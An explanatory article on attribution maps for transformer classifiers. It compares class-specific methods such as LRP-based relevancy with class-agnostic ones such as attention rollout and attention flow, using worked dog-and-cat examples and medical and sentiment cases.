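# Class-specific and class-agnostic attribution in transformer models, and the relevancy methods of Chefer and colleagues

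## Transformer classifiers, class scores and attribution maps

An attribution map gives every part of a model's input a score for how much it mattered to one of the model's outputs. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels or small squares, and people usually view the map as a heatmap over the image. For a text classifier, the parts are words or pieces of words.

A classifier has one output for each class it can recognise, so for a photograph of a cat beside a dog, one can ask which parts of the image mattered to the "cat" output and which to the "dog" output. Class-specific methods give a different attribution map for each output, while class-agnostic methods give the same map for both. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) observed that many methods in use for image models give much the same map whichever class is chosen. They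 designed a class-specific method for transformers, a type of neural network that dominates language processing and has spread to vision. They presented it in 2021 at CVPR, a computer vision conference, and published a simpler second method the same year.

### Tokens and the [CLS] token

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which was designed for machine translation. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described a model that uses only the encoder half of that design, trained for tasks such as classifying text. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, or ViT, which applies the same encoder to images with as few changes as possible.

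All of these models work on a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word, and BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. In an image, a token is a square patch. An image of H by W pixels cut into P-by-P patches gives HW/P² tokens, so a 224-by-224 image with 16-by-16 patches becomes a sequence of 196 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector of numbers (768 in the smallest ViT) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

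Both BERT and ViT put an extra token, the classification token [CLS], at the front of the sequence. It corresponds to no word or patch. It starts as the same learned vector for every input, and by the last layer it has gathered information from the other tokens. The classifier uses only the final [CLS] vector. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that the other tokens and the middle layers hold useful information that this vector discards. Using only [CLS] is convenient for attribution, however, because a patch can influence the class scores only through what reaches [CLS].

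### Attention, heads and skip connections

Tokens exchange information through attention. For each token the model computes three vectors, each by multiplying the token's current vector by a learned matrix: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every token in the sequence, including i itself. It divides each product by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and converts the results into positive weights that add up to one. The update is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

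A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = AV.

A is the attention matrix, with one row and one column per token, and each row adds up to one. Row i holds the weights token i uses to mix the values of all the tokens, so the [CLS] row shows how much [CLS] drew from each patch in that layer. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues divided the dot products by √d because they suspected that large ones would push softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny and training stalls.

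Each layer does this several times in parallel, in copies called heads, each with its own learned matrices. The model joins the heads' outputs and passes them through one more matrix. The smallest ViT has 12 layers of 12 heads, which makes 144 attention matrices for a single image, each of size 197 by 197 when the image has 196 patches. Producing one heatmap requires combining these matrices. Rollout, for example, averages the matrices across heads and multiplies the results across layers.

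Attention is also only part of a layer. After it comes a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. Around both parts runs a skip connection, which adds a part's input to its output:

z′ = attention(z) + z, and then z″ = network(z′) + z′

(leaving out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, before each part). A token therefore carries its earlier content forward even when all its attention weights fall on other tokens. The small network in ViT uses the GELU activation function. Unlike the older and simpler ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, GELU can output negative values. This causes problems for methods designed for ReLU.

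### Logits, softmax and sigmoid

The last step is a linear layer. Each class c has its own weight vector w_c. The model takes the dot product of w_c and the final [CLS] vector and usually adds a constant b_c, the bias. The result is the class's logit, y_c, which can be any real number. All classes share the same [CLS] vector and the computation that produced it, so their logits differ only because of w_c and b_c.

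Softmax turns logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(y_c) / Σ_k exp(y_k),

where the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a model with two classes gives "cat" a logit of 2 and "dog" a logit of 3. The probabilities are then 27% and 73%. If the dog logit drops to 1 while the cat logit stays where it is, the cat's probability jumps to 73%, although nothing about the cat has changed. Under softmax the classes compete for a fixed total.

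The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−y_c)), treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The same logits of 2 and 3 give probabilities of 88% for cat and 95% for dog, and changing the dog's logit does not affect the cat's probability. This suits images with several labels, which is why *Deep Patch Learning for Weakly Supervised Object Classification and Discovery* (2017) rejects softmax for them and trains one binary classifier per class.

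Pictures with several valid classes are common even in data that assumes one label per image. The standard benchmark, ImageNet, has 1,000 classes and gives each picture one official label, but *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that more than a fifth of its images contain objects from at least two of those classes. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), a relabelling project, adds that many images hold several objects of comparable prominence, and that choosing the "dominant" one is a matter of judgement. Training can also take account of this. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found that replacing the softmax objective with a sigmoid one consistently improved the accuracy of a family of convolutional networks, the older type of image model. The choice of class to explain therefore matters for ordinary photographs, not only for test images composed to contain a cat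 and a dog.

### Choosing the output to explain

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, include this choice in their definition. For a network with inputs x_1 to x_N and several outputs, an attribution method takes one target output and returns a number for each input's contribution to it. These numbers form the map when arranged in the shape of the original image or sentence. Positive numbers mark inputs that raised the output, and negative numbers mark inputs that lowered it.

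The target output is usually that of the correct class, but it need not be. Chefer and colleagues write the target class as t and note that it can differ from the class the model predicts. For example, if the model predicts "dog", one can still ask which parts of the picture supported "cat". When the prediction is wrong, this is often more useful than asking what supported "dog".

Attribution methods can use either a class's logit or its probability, and most work uses the logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, generated artificial images to maximise a class's output. They maximised the logit because a probability can also rise when the other classes' scores fall, and they found that images made with the probability looked worse. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, give saturation as a second reason. Suppose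 the logit of a sigmoid output is the sum of two inputs. When only the first input is on, at 100, it accounts for the whole rise in probability from 0.5 to 1. When both are at 100, the probability still rises only to 1, so each input gets half the credit, even though each still adds 100 to the logit.

The logit has its own weakness. As Shrikumar and colleagues also point out, a quantity that adds the same amount to every logit cancels in the softmax and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A map of the logit will still show that quantity as evidence for the target class.

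### Tracing a score back with gradients

The gradient of a logit with respect to an input is the rate at which the logit changes when that input changes slightly. One backward pass through the network, as used in training, gives the gradient for every input. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel and called the result a saliency map.

A gradient measures how sensitive a class score is to each pixel, and the score can be sensitive to pixels that show nothing relevant to the class. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a scooter in a street. The empty road gets large gradients, plausibly because motorbike-like shapes there would raise the "scooter" score, but the road itself is hardly evidence of a scooter. The textbook *Introduction to Computer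 Vision* (2026) therefore seems too generous when it describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at".

Gradient times input, x_j · ∂y_t/∂x_j, multiplies each gradient by the value of its input, so the attribution also reflects what is present in the input. The difference from the gradient alone is easiest to see in a linear model with two inputs, x_1 = 4 and x_2 = 1, and no biases. If the cat logit is 1·x_1 − 2·x_2 and the dog logit is 0.5·x_1 + 1·x_2, they equal 2 and 3, the logits used above.

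| Input | Value | Gradient, cat | Gradient × input, cat | Gradient, dog | Gradient × input, dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| x_2 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 3 |

The size of the gradient ranks x_2 as the more important input for both classes, while gradient times input ranks x_1 higher. Both rankings are valid, because the gradient shows which input to change to move the score and the product shows where the current score came from. The sign also matters, because x_2 counts against "cat" and for "dog", and a saliency map that keeps only absolute values would hide this.

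The products add up exactly to the logit in the linear case, but generally not in a deep network. The gradient can also miss inputs that affect the output. Shrikumar and colleagues construct a small ReLU network whose output falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when both inputs go from 0 to −1. Both gradients are zero at that point because the ReLU is inactive, so gradient times input assigns zero attribution to the two inputs that caused the fall.

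### Tracing a score back with relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, takes a different route. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the chosen score as a fixed quantity, called relevance, and hand it back through the network one layer at a time until all of it lies on the input. At a linear layer, let x_j be the inputs, w_ji the weight from input j to output i, and R_i the relevance already placed on output i. The basic rule is

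R_j = Σ_i ( x_j w_ji / Σ_k x_k w_ki ) · R_i.

The term x_j w_ji is the contribution of input j to output i in the forward pass, and the sum in the denominator is the contribution of all the inputs. Each output's relevance is divided among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. If an input feeds several outputs, its relevance is the sum of its shares from each.

For "cat" in the example, the starting relevance is the logit, 2. Input x_1 contributed 4 to the logit, a share of 4/2 = 2, so it receives a relevance of 2 × 2 = 4. Input x_2 contributed −2, a share of −2/2 = −1, so it receives −1 × 2 = −2. These values equal gradient times input, as they must in a single linear layer. Chefer and colleagues start with a relevance of 1 on the target class and 0 on every other class. The shares are unchanged, so x_1 receives 2 and x_2 receives −1.

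In both versions the relevance on the inputs adds up to what was on the output. This property is conservation:

Σ_j R_j = Σ_i R_i at every layer.

This property is appealing because it means that the map accounts for the whole score. However, a bias contributes to the output without belonging to any input, so its portion has to be distributed somehow. Bach and colleagues spread it evenly over the inputs in their linear example. The shares also become enormous when contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 4 and −3.99 sum to 0.01, which makes the shares 400 and −399. A common remedy is to add a small constant, ε, to the magnitude of the denominator, but this loses a little relevance.

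Conservation alone does not make a map meaningful, as Bach and colleagues illustrate with a counterexample. Dividing the "cat" score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution would give 1.33 to x_1 and 0.67 to x_2. These add up to the correct total of 2, but x_2 now appears as evidence for the cat when it lowered the score. A related variant of LRP, which passes relevance only along positive contributions, also conserves the total. What a map means therefore depends on how the rule divides the relevance. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude more generally that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

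LRP and the gradient are closely related. Shrikumar and colleagues prove that in a network with piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU, the basic rule gives exactly gradient times input, provided that the denominators include the biases. The denominator at each layer cancels against the activation in the next, leaving only the weights along each path. Ancona and colleagues extend the comparison to other activation functions, showing that the basic rule amounts to a gradient computed with f(z)/z, the ratio of an activation function's output to its input, in place of the true slope. The equivalence does not hold in a transformer, because GELU is curved and attention multiplies two sets of activations, A and V, whereas the basic rule is designed for activations multiplied by fixed weights.

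## What it means for an attribution to be class-specific

One can write an attribution map as a function E(x, t) of the input x and the target class t. One can then test whether a method is class-specific by changing t, with the model and input fixed, and comparing the scores.

The class t is easy to leave out. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) defines an explanation method as a function of an image and a model, and adds the class only as a subscript when it comes to particular methods. Papers that publish heatmaps can leave the class unstated. Grad-CAM, a heatmap method for convolutional networks, weights a layer's features by the gradient of a class score. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM and similar methods to vision transformers. Most did not fully describe how they adapted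 the method, and one of the choices they often left implicit was the gradient target, the output whose gradient is computed.

### Four terms

A map is class-agnostic by construction if its formula does not contain the class t. The formula alone then establishes that E(x, t) = E(x, u) for every model, every input x and every pair of classes t and u. Rollout, for example, multiplies attention matrices, which the model computes before any logit, so its result is fixed for a given input, as Chefer and colleagues note.

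A map is class-insensitive if its formula contains t but its scores hardly change when t changes. This is an empirical finding about a particular method, model and set of images. For example, in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) applied LRP to three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. For each image, they made one map for each of the three highest-scoring classes and a fourth for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. The maps differed between images, but the four maps for any one image were almost identical and highlighted the same foreground objects, whichever class the relevance came from.

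When judging whether two maps are "almost identical", it makes sense to count proportional maps as the same. If every score in one map is double the score in the other, the two heatmaps look the same, because software usually rescales a map to run from 0 to 1 before displaying it. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial that uses the term "class-invariant behaviour", compares maps by rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores and so is unaffected by scale.

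Papers often use "class-agnostic" for both situations. Chefer and colleagues describe a group of gradient methods as class-agnostic "at least in practice", although these methods start from the gradient of a chosen class. "Class-insensitive" is more accurate, because such methods might still separate the classes on another model, whereas rollout does not depend on t in any model.

A map is class-specific if it changes with the target class t to follow what the model used for t. Formally, it matches C(x, t), the true contribution of each part of the input x to the logit y_t, for every t and not only for the predicted class. This property is easier to define than to verify, because any division of credit in a deep network rests on assumptions and there is no agreed C. Chefer and colleagues call their method class-specific "by construction", but construction can guarantee only that t enters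 the calculation. We need separate evidence that the scores follow the model's use of the input.

A contrastive map compares two classes. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) distinguishes the plain question "why P?" from the contrastive question "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q the foil. A class-specific map for "dog" corresponds to the plain question because it shows what raised or lowered the dog logit, while a contrastive map shows what put the dog logit above the cat logit. Anything that supports both classes equally appears in the class-specific map but not in the contrastive one.

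Someone who asks "why dog?" about a photograph may, without noticing, be asking why the model did not answer "cat". *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* reports that most authors in the area think all why-questions are contrastive, even when nobody states the foil. Gu and colleagues' term "class-discriminative" covers both ideas, since they want the map for each class to show that class's object and also want to find the pixels that set one class apart from the others.

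### Classes that share their evidence

Suppose a model distinguishes two similar breeds of dog, and a photograph shows one of them. The same muzzle, ears and fur may raise both logits, and then the maps for the two breeds should look alike. If the two classes had the same weight vector and bias in the last layer, their logits would be the same function of the image, and any difference between the maps would be an error. Real breeds will have similar weights rather than equal ones, but similar maps may still be right.

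This affects the choice of classes to compare. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022), a study of time-series classifiers, compares the maps for the most and least likely classes to avoid picking two overlapping categories. *CASE* (2025) instead compares the two highest-scoring classes and counts how many of the most salient pixels their maps share. This is more demanding, but when the two classes are closely related breeds, it can penalise a method for correctly showing that the model uses the same evidence for both. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) deals with similar classes more directly. For pairs of bird classes, it subtracts one map from the other and compares the result with the body parts on which the two classes differ. This is sensible as long as the model relies on the same parts as the human annotators.

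Similar maps can also reflect a fault in the classifier. Löffler and colleagues point out that low sensitivity to the class may mean that the map is misleading, or that the model never learned the right features for each class. If a model's "cow" and "sheep" logits both rose mainly because of green pasture, accurate maps for both classes would highlight the pasture. A user could not tell from the maps alone whether the fault was in the model or the attribution method.

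### Change that explains nothing

An attribution map can change with the class without reflecting how the model computes any class's score. For example, one could shuffle an image's rollout scores among its patches, using the class number to select the shuffle. Each class would then have its own map, and the maps for two classes would be close to uncorrelated on average. A less artificial error would be to swap the correct maps for "dog" and "cat". The maps would still differ by the right amount and in the right places, but each would be assigned to the wrong class.

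Li and colleagues treat low similarity between the maps for different classes as a "necessity check", which every good method must pass but a bad method can also pass. Löffler and colleagues add that a sensitivity score is meaningful only if the map is also faithful, meaning that its high-scoring inputs influence the prediction, and "sane", meaning that randomising the model's weights changes the map.

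The problem also occurs with real methods. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) measured the average distance between maps for different classes. Deep Taylor decomposition, the framework behind several LRP rules, gave a larger distance than two older methods that were plainly class-insensitive, but the paper concluded from individual maps that it was class-insensitive too. This distance can grow for reasons unrelated to evidence. For example, the scores (1, 2) and (2, 4) are some distance apart but make the same heatmap.

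The shuffled map has no connection to the score of the class it is meant to explain. *What You See Is What You Classify* (2022) illustrates such a connection. For images containing dogs, the average "dog" probability was 58.0% on the full image. In one of the paper's comparisons, it stayed at 57.6% when only the region selected by a "dog" mask was visible, and fell to 6% or less with masks for four other classes. We would not expect shuffled maps to produce this pattern.

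### A class that is absent from the image

Views differ on what the map for "cat" should look like when the image contains no cat. According to *There and Back Again* (2020), a study of gradient and propagation methods on convolutional networks, the map for the least likely class should be uninformative because that class is not in the image, so its correlation with the map for the most likely class should be close to zero. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review, reports a stricter view from Wagner and colleagues, who argue that the map should be empty if the image contains no evidence for the class.

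These expectations suit maps that show only positive evidence, but not signed maps, because the reasons for a low score can be visible in the image. Gupta and Arora (2019) show this in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* with a network that classifies handwritten digits. They gave it a 3 and computed gradient times input for the labels "7" and "5". Pixels expected in those digits received positive scores, and pixels that should have been blank received negative ones. The map for "7" therefore shows where the 3 resembles a 7 and where it differs, which is useful even though the image contains no 7.

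Measurements on photographs are consistent with this. *There and Back Again* compared the maps for the most and least likely classes on 1,000 ImageNet images and found negative correlations for methods that add up signed contributions. The paper's explanation is that the network has learned opposed relationships between such classes, so features that count for one count against the other. If that is right, the negative correlation is a property of the model that accurate maps should reproduce, and zero correlation is the wrong target for signed maps. Li and colleagues use a more suitable criterion, a similarity near or below zero.

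A method that fixes the total relevance at a nonzero value can't produce an empty map. For example, if relevance starts at 1 on the target class and every layer conserves it, the input scores add up to 1 even when the class is absent. Rescaling each heatmap to run from 0 to 1 has a similar effect, since it makes weak evidence look as bright as strong evidence. Someone looking at a "cat" map therefore needs to see the cat logit or probability next to it, or they may mistake very weak evidence for a confident finding.

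### One logit for two classes

Many yes-or-no classifiers have a single logit, y. The probability of "yes" is sigmoid(y), and the probability of "no" is 1 − sigmoid(y), which equals sigmoid(−y). The logit for "no" is therefore −y. Changing the sign of an output changes the sign of its gradient, so for gradient times input

E(x, no) = −E(x, yes).

Every nonzero score changes, but the second map adds no information to the first. Löffler and colleagues accordingly expect nearly inverted maps in binary classification. A class-specific method should behave this way, because evidence for "no" is evidence against "yes". For the same reason, class-specific and contrastive maps coincide here.

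The example also shows that the result depends on how signs are treated. Taking absolute values makes the two maps identical, so a method that separated the classes perfectly no longer distinguishes them. If only the positive scores are kept, the maps have no patch in common. In LRP, the result also depends on the starting value. Under the basic rule, starting from y for "yes" and −y for "no" gives opposite maps. Starting from 1 for both gives the same map, because the rule divides each contribution by the total and the two minus signs cancel.

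When the evidence for two classes differs, their attribution maps must also differ, because a single map would be wrong for at least one class. This difference is not enough to show that the maps are correct, since shuffling a map's values also changes it. When two classes share the same evidence, a difference between their maps is not desirable.

### A worked example: dog, cat and grass

The true contributions C(x, t) can be computed by hand in a small enough model, such as a single attention layer with two heads, no skip connection and no bias. In this example, [CLS] attends to three patches, which show a dog, a cat and grass. The attention weights from [CLS] to the patches are A₁ = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) in head 1 and A₂ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) in head 2.

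Once the attention weights are given, every step from the patches' value vectors to the logit is linear. One can therefore reduce each value vector to a single number per class, v, which is the amount the patch would add to the logit if it received an attention weight of 1 in that head. The logit is

y_t = Σ_h Σ_j A_h,j · v_h,j,t,

where h runs over the heads and j over the patches. The contribution of a patch is the sum of its terms from both heads.

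| Patch | Attention, heads 1 and 2 | Values for dog, heads 1 and 2 | Contribution to dog | Values for cat, heads 1 and 2 | Contribution to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.7, 0.2 | 4, 0 | 2.8 | −2, 0 | −1.4 |
| Cat | 0.2, 0.5 | −1, −2 | −1.2 | 1, 4 | 2.2 |
| Grass | 0.1, 0.3 | 0, 2 | 0.6 | 0, 2 | 0.6 |
| Logit | | | 2.2 | | 1.4 |

The cat patch, for instance, contributes 0.2 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−2) = −1.2 to the dog logit. If these are the only two classes, softmax gives "dog" a probability of 69%.

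The correct signed maps are therefore (2.8, −1.2, 0.6) for "dog" and (−1.4, 2.2, 0.6) for "cat". Each animal's patch raises the logit of its own class and lowers the other's, while the grass adds 0.6 to both. Setting the dog patch's values to zero, with the attention weights unchanged, lowers the dog logit from 2.2 to −0.6 and raises the cat logit from 1.4 to 2.8, which matches these maps.

Both classes share the same attention column, so the difference between the two maps comes entirely from the values. This is one reason Chefer and colleagues call it "myopic" to reduce a head to its attention scores.

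The example holds the attention weights fixed, so it gives a patch no credit for influencing them through its key, as it would in a real transformer. It also leaves out later layers, which mix the patches further. Because the correct answer is known in this example, it can be used to check what each method returns.

### Whole objects or deciding details

Even when the target class is fixed, people disagree about what a good map should show. Chefer and colleagues describe two expectations in their introduction. One is that the map should contain all the pixels of the object, which helps applications that reuse the map, such as segmentation, and makes a good impression on viewers. The other is that it should pick out the few places that cause the predicted label to dominate. They don't take a side, but describe their approach as mechanistic and aim to do well on the field's accepted benchmarks.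 The benchmarks they use test for both qualities. A map scores well on segmentation if it covers the object, and on tests that remove patches and track the prediction if it finds what the prediction depends on.

Li and colleagues hold that a good map need not cover the whole object, since the model may rely on a few distinctive regions. A stronger objection to judging maps by coverage is that the model may not be using the object at all. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* describes a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An accurate map for this classifier would highlight the snow and so score badly against an outline of the animal.

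A more recent paper on vision transformers, *Revisiting LRP* (2025), passes relevance to the vectors that encode each patch's position, which earlier versions of LRP for transformers left out. In pictures of a snake, a bird and a shark, maps made from this positional relevance alone spread over the entire object, whereas the baseline method selected a few patches. The fuller maps may be more pleasing to look at, but the two performed about equally in tests that perturbed the input, which gives no reason to think either is more accurate.

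Part of the disagreement seems to come from confusing the parts of an image that raise a label's score with the parts that favour that label over others. For two similar dog breeds, a class-specific map might properly cover most of the dog, while a contrastive map would shrink to the markings that tell the breeds apart. Which parts raise the score is a fact about the model and can't be assumed in advance. In the worked example, the correct map for "dog" gives the grass a score of 0.6 because the grass raised the dog logit, even though it isn't part of the dog.

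## Attention maps that are the same for every class

A transformer already computes attention weights for every prediction, so using them for an attribution map takes the least extra computation. The simplest such map, raw attention, is the [CLS] row of the last layer's attention matrix, averaged over the heads.

By the last layer, a token's vector no longer describes only its own patch or word, because every earlier layer has mixed in content from other tokens. To measure the effect, Abnar and Zuidema (*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, 2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time, recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared these changes with the attention from [CLS]. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and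 0.29 in the last. Above the third layer, the attention weights were almost uniform.

### Rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. Rollout, the more widely used, multiplies the layers' attention matrices together. Let Ā_l be the head-averaged attention matrix of layer l. Because of the skip connection, if we ignore the value matrices, the layer computes

z′ = Ā_l z + z = (Ā_l + I) z,

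where I is the identity matrix. Without I, the calculation would treat each token as if it discarded its earlier content at every layer. Each row of Ā_l + I adds up to two, so halving it restores a total of one:

Â_l = ½Ā_l + ½I, rollout = Â_L · … · Â_2 · Â_1.

The map is the [CLS] row of this product. Chefer and colleagues omit the halving from their formula. This multiplies every score by the same constant, so the heatmap doesn't change.

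*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains that the matrix product is a sum over paths. For example, a two-layer model might have the following attention weights, with the identity included. In the second layer, [CLS] puts weights of 0.6 on itself, 0.3 on a dog patch and 0.1 on a cat patch. In the first layer, these three tokens put weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 on the dog patch. The dog patch reaches [CLS] by three paths, so its rollout score is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.34.

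Rollout treats attention weights as proportions of information, a considerable simplification. It gives the skip connection and the attention update equal shares, whatever their actual sizes, and omits the value vectors and the small network in each layer. It still did much better than raw attention on the verb task, with a correlation of 0.71 in the last layer. For a pretrained language model fine-tuned to classify sentiment, Abnar and Zuidema compared the maps with input gradients instead, and the correlation was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

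### Attention flow

Attention flow, the other proposal, treats the weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes. An input token's score is the largest total flow the pipes can carry between that token and [CLS]. A single path carries as much as its narrowest pipe allows, so in the example the dog patch scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6. In deeper models, paths share pipes, so one can't simply add up their flows and needs a maximum-flow algorithm instead. The running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout, and Chefer and colleagues left attention flow out of their experiments for this reason. On the verb task, attention flow's final correlation was 0.70, about the same as rollout's.

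Attention flow also has a theoretical argument in its favour. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, prove that the flows within a layer are Shapley values, a standard way to divide a payoff fairly among the players who produced it. Raw attention weights are not Shapley values, except in a degenerate case. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) works out a version in which the payoff is the flow itself, and describes the correspondence as trivial. It also suggests that the earlier construction may give unequal shares to equal players. Even if the theorem holds, it guarantees a fair division of attention flow, not of any class's score.

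### No class in the formula

None of these three formulas contains the target class t. Replacing the weight vectors w_c in the last linear layer with random numbers, or swapping the labels "dog" and "cat", would not change the maps. Training does shape attention, so a model trained to recognise animals may well attend to animals, but the maps are the same whichever animal is the target class.

In the earlier example with a dog, a cat and grass, averaging the two heads' attention weights gives (0.45, 0.35, 0.20). With only one attention layer, rollout and attention flow give this map too. (Adding the identity would move half of the total to [CLS] itself and leave the patches in the same proportions.)

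| Patch | Attention map, either class | True contribution to dog | True contribution to cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.45 | 2.8 | −1.4 |
| Cat | 0.35 | −1.2 | 2.2 |
| Grass | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If we read the attention map as showing support for a class, it ranks the patches wrongly for both classes. For "dog", it ranks the cat patch above the grass patch, although the cat patch lowered the dog logit and the grass patch raised it. For "cat", the top-ranked patch is the only one that lowered the cat logit. If we read the map as showing only the size of each patch's effect, the ranking is right for "dog" and wrong for "cat".

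Averaging over heads can also hide cancellation. Suppose two heads each give a patch an attention weight of 0.5, but the patch's value for some class is 3 in one head and −3 in the other. The patch contributes nothing to that class's logit, but its average attention is 0.5. Chefer and colleagues make the same criticism of rollout, which can give a token a high score when its positive and negative contributions should have cancelled.

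### The argument from several active outputs

The case against using such maps to explain a class score can be set out as follows:

1. The reader wants to know why class t scored as it did.
2. The map for t is identical to the map for another class, u.
3. The model's evidence for t and its evidence for u lie in different places.
4. Therefore the map is wrong for at least one of the two classes.

Someone comparing two training methods may only want to see where each model's attention goes, not why it predicted a particular class. But most published heatmaps appear next to a predicted label, and readers tend to take a heatmap beside the word "malignant" as an explanation of that prediction, even if its author didn't intend it as one.

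The second step follows from the formulas, but the names of methods can be misleading. Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, note that rollout gives the same explanation whatever class the model predicts, and so use a variant that multiplies the attention by the gradient of a class score. Their results tables label this variant "Rollout", but the argument does not apply to it because its formula depends on the class.

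The claim that different classes rely on different places in the image is the easiest to dispute. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) argues that when an image contains only one class, all 1,000 of a model's outputs rely on the same region, because the transformer ignores the background. If so, a single map could show the right region for every class. But it is doubtful that transformers ignore the background. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) reports that standard vision transformers often rely on background features, and shows one that classifies a cat correctly without attending to it. This evidence consists of attention maps, so it can't settle what the model used, but it is hard to reconcile with a model that ignores everything except the object.

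The argument still works if the evidence for two classes is in the same place, as long as the same patch affects the two classes differently. In the table above, the dog patch strongly raises one logit and strongly lowers the other. A single map might show where the model found its evidence for both classes, but it could not show what raised each score. The third step can therefore be weakened to say that the true contributions to t and u are not proportional, which should hold for most pairs of classes other than near-duplicates.

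### Four cases

Chefer and colleagues show several images that contain objects from two classes, with a map for each class from every method they compare. Rollout necessarily produces the same map for both classes. If it highlights both animals in a photograph of a cat and a dog, a reader who asks about the cat also sees the dog highlighted and can't tell whether the dog counted against the "cat" class.

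Class-specific maps matter more for medical scans, because one scan can show several conditions at once. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) describes a chest X-ray system with 14 output classes. In side views, its maps for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) concentrate on the angle at the base of the lung where fluid collects. Its maps for lung lesions and pneumonia spread into areas that show other conditions. This happened with seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, even though each can target a single class. The paper attributes the problem to the classifier, which had few examples of some conditions, so the maps may reflect real confusion in the model. Rollout could not show whether the model confused the conditions, because it would produce the same map for all 14 findings however well the model distinguished them.

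In text, the information missing from an attention map is often whether a word counts for or against a class. Suppose a film review praises the acting and complains about the plot. A good map for "positive" should give the praise a positive score and the complaint a negative one, but attention weights are never negative, so both can only appear as important. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) separately requires a faithful explanation to show the direction of a feature's effect as well as its size. In an example from Abnar and Zuidema's verb task, the model correctly chose a singular verb for the subject "article" in a sentence that also contained the plural "systems". Rollout and attention flow gave relatively high weights to both nouns, although "article" pointed to a singular verb and "systems" to a plural one.

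Their blank-out test would not have exposed the problem. With only two classes, each word is equally important to "singular" and "plural", ignoring the direction of the change, so a class-agnostic map can score well.

A wrong prediction can still come with a sensible-looking map. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a photograph of a dog with two essentially identical attention maps, one presented as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". If the model had answered "flute", the map would still have highlighted the dog, and someone who saw only the map might have concluded that the model was working properly. Rudin therefore objects to showing maps only for the correct class, since the maps could be identical for all classes even if the model were always wrong.

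People are easily satisfied by such maps. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), people judged an opinion-analysis model's attention maps sensible about nine times in ten. But using the attention weights to search for the most influential word took about 17 attempts on average, more than searching in random order.

Comparing the maps for different classes can help diagnose an error. Barekatain and Glocker examined a monocyte that their model had classified as an immature granulocyte with 67% confidence. The Grad-CAM map for the wrong class was strong around the nucleus, while the map for the right class was weaker and more diffuse. They suggest that the model misinterpreted the shape and texture of the nucleus and had not learned monocytes well enough. This is a guess from two heatmaps, but it can be tested. Rollout would not have allowed the comparison, because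 it gives the same map for every class.

### Where class-agnostic maps are enough

Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout to estimate how information from the input reaches later layers, and none of this makes it bad for that purpose. They offered their methods as diagnostic tools and warned about the simplifying assumptions.

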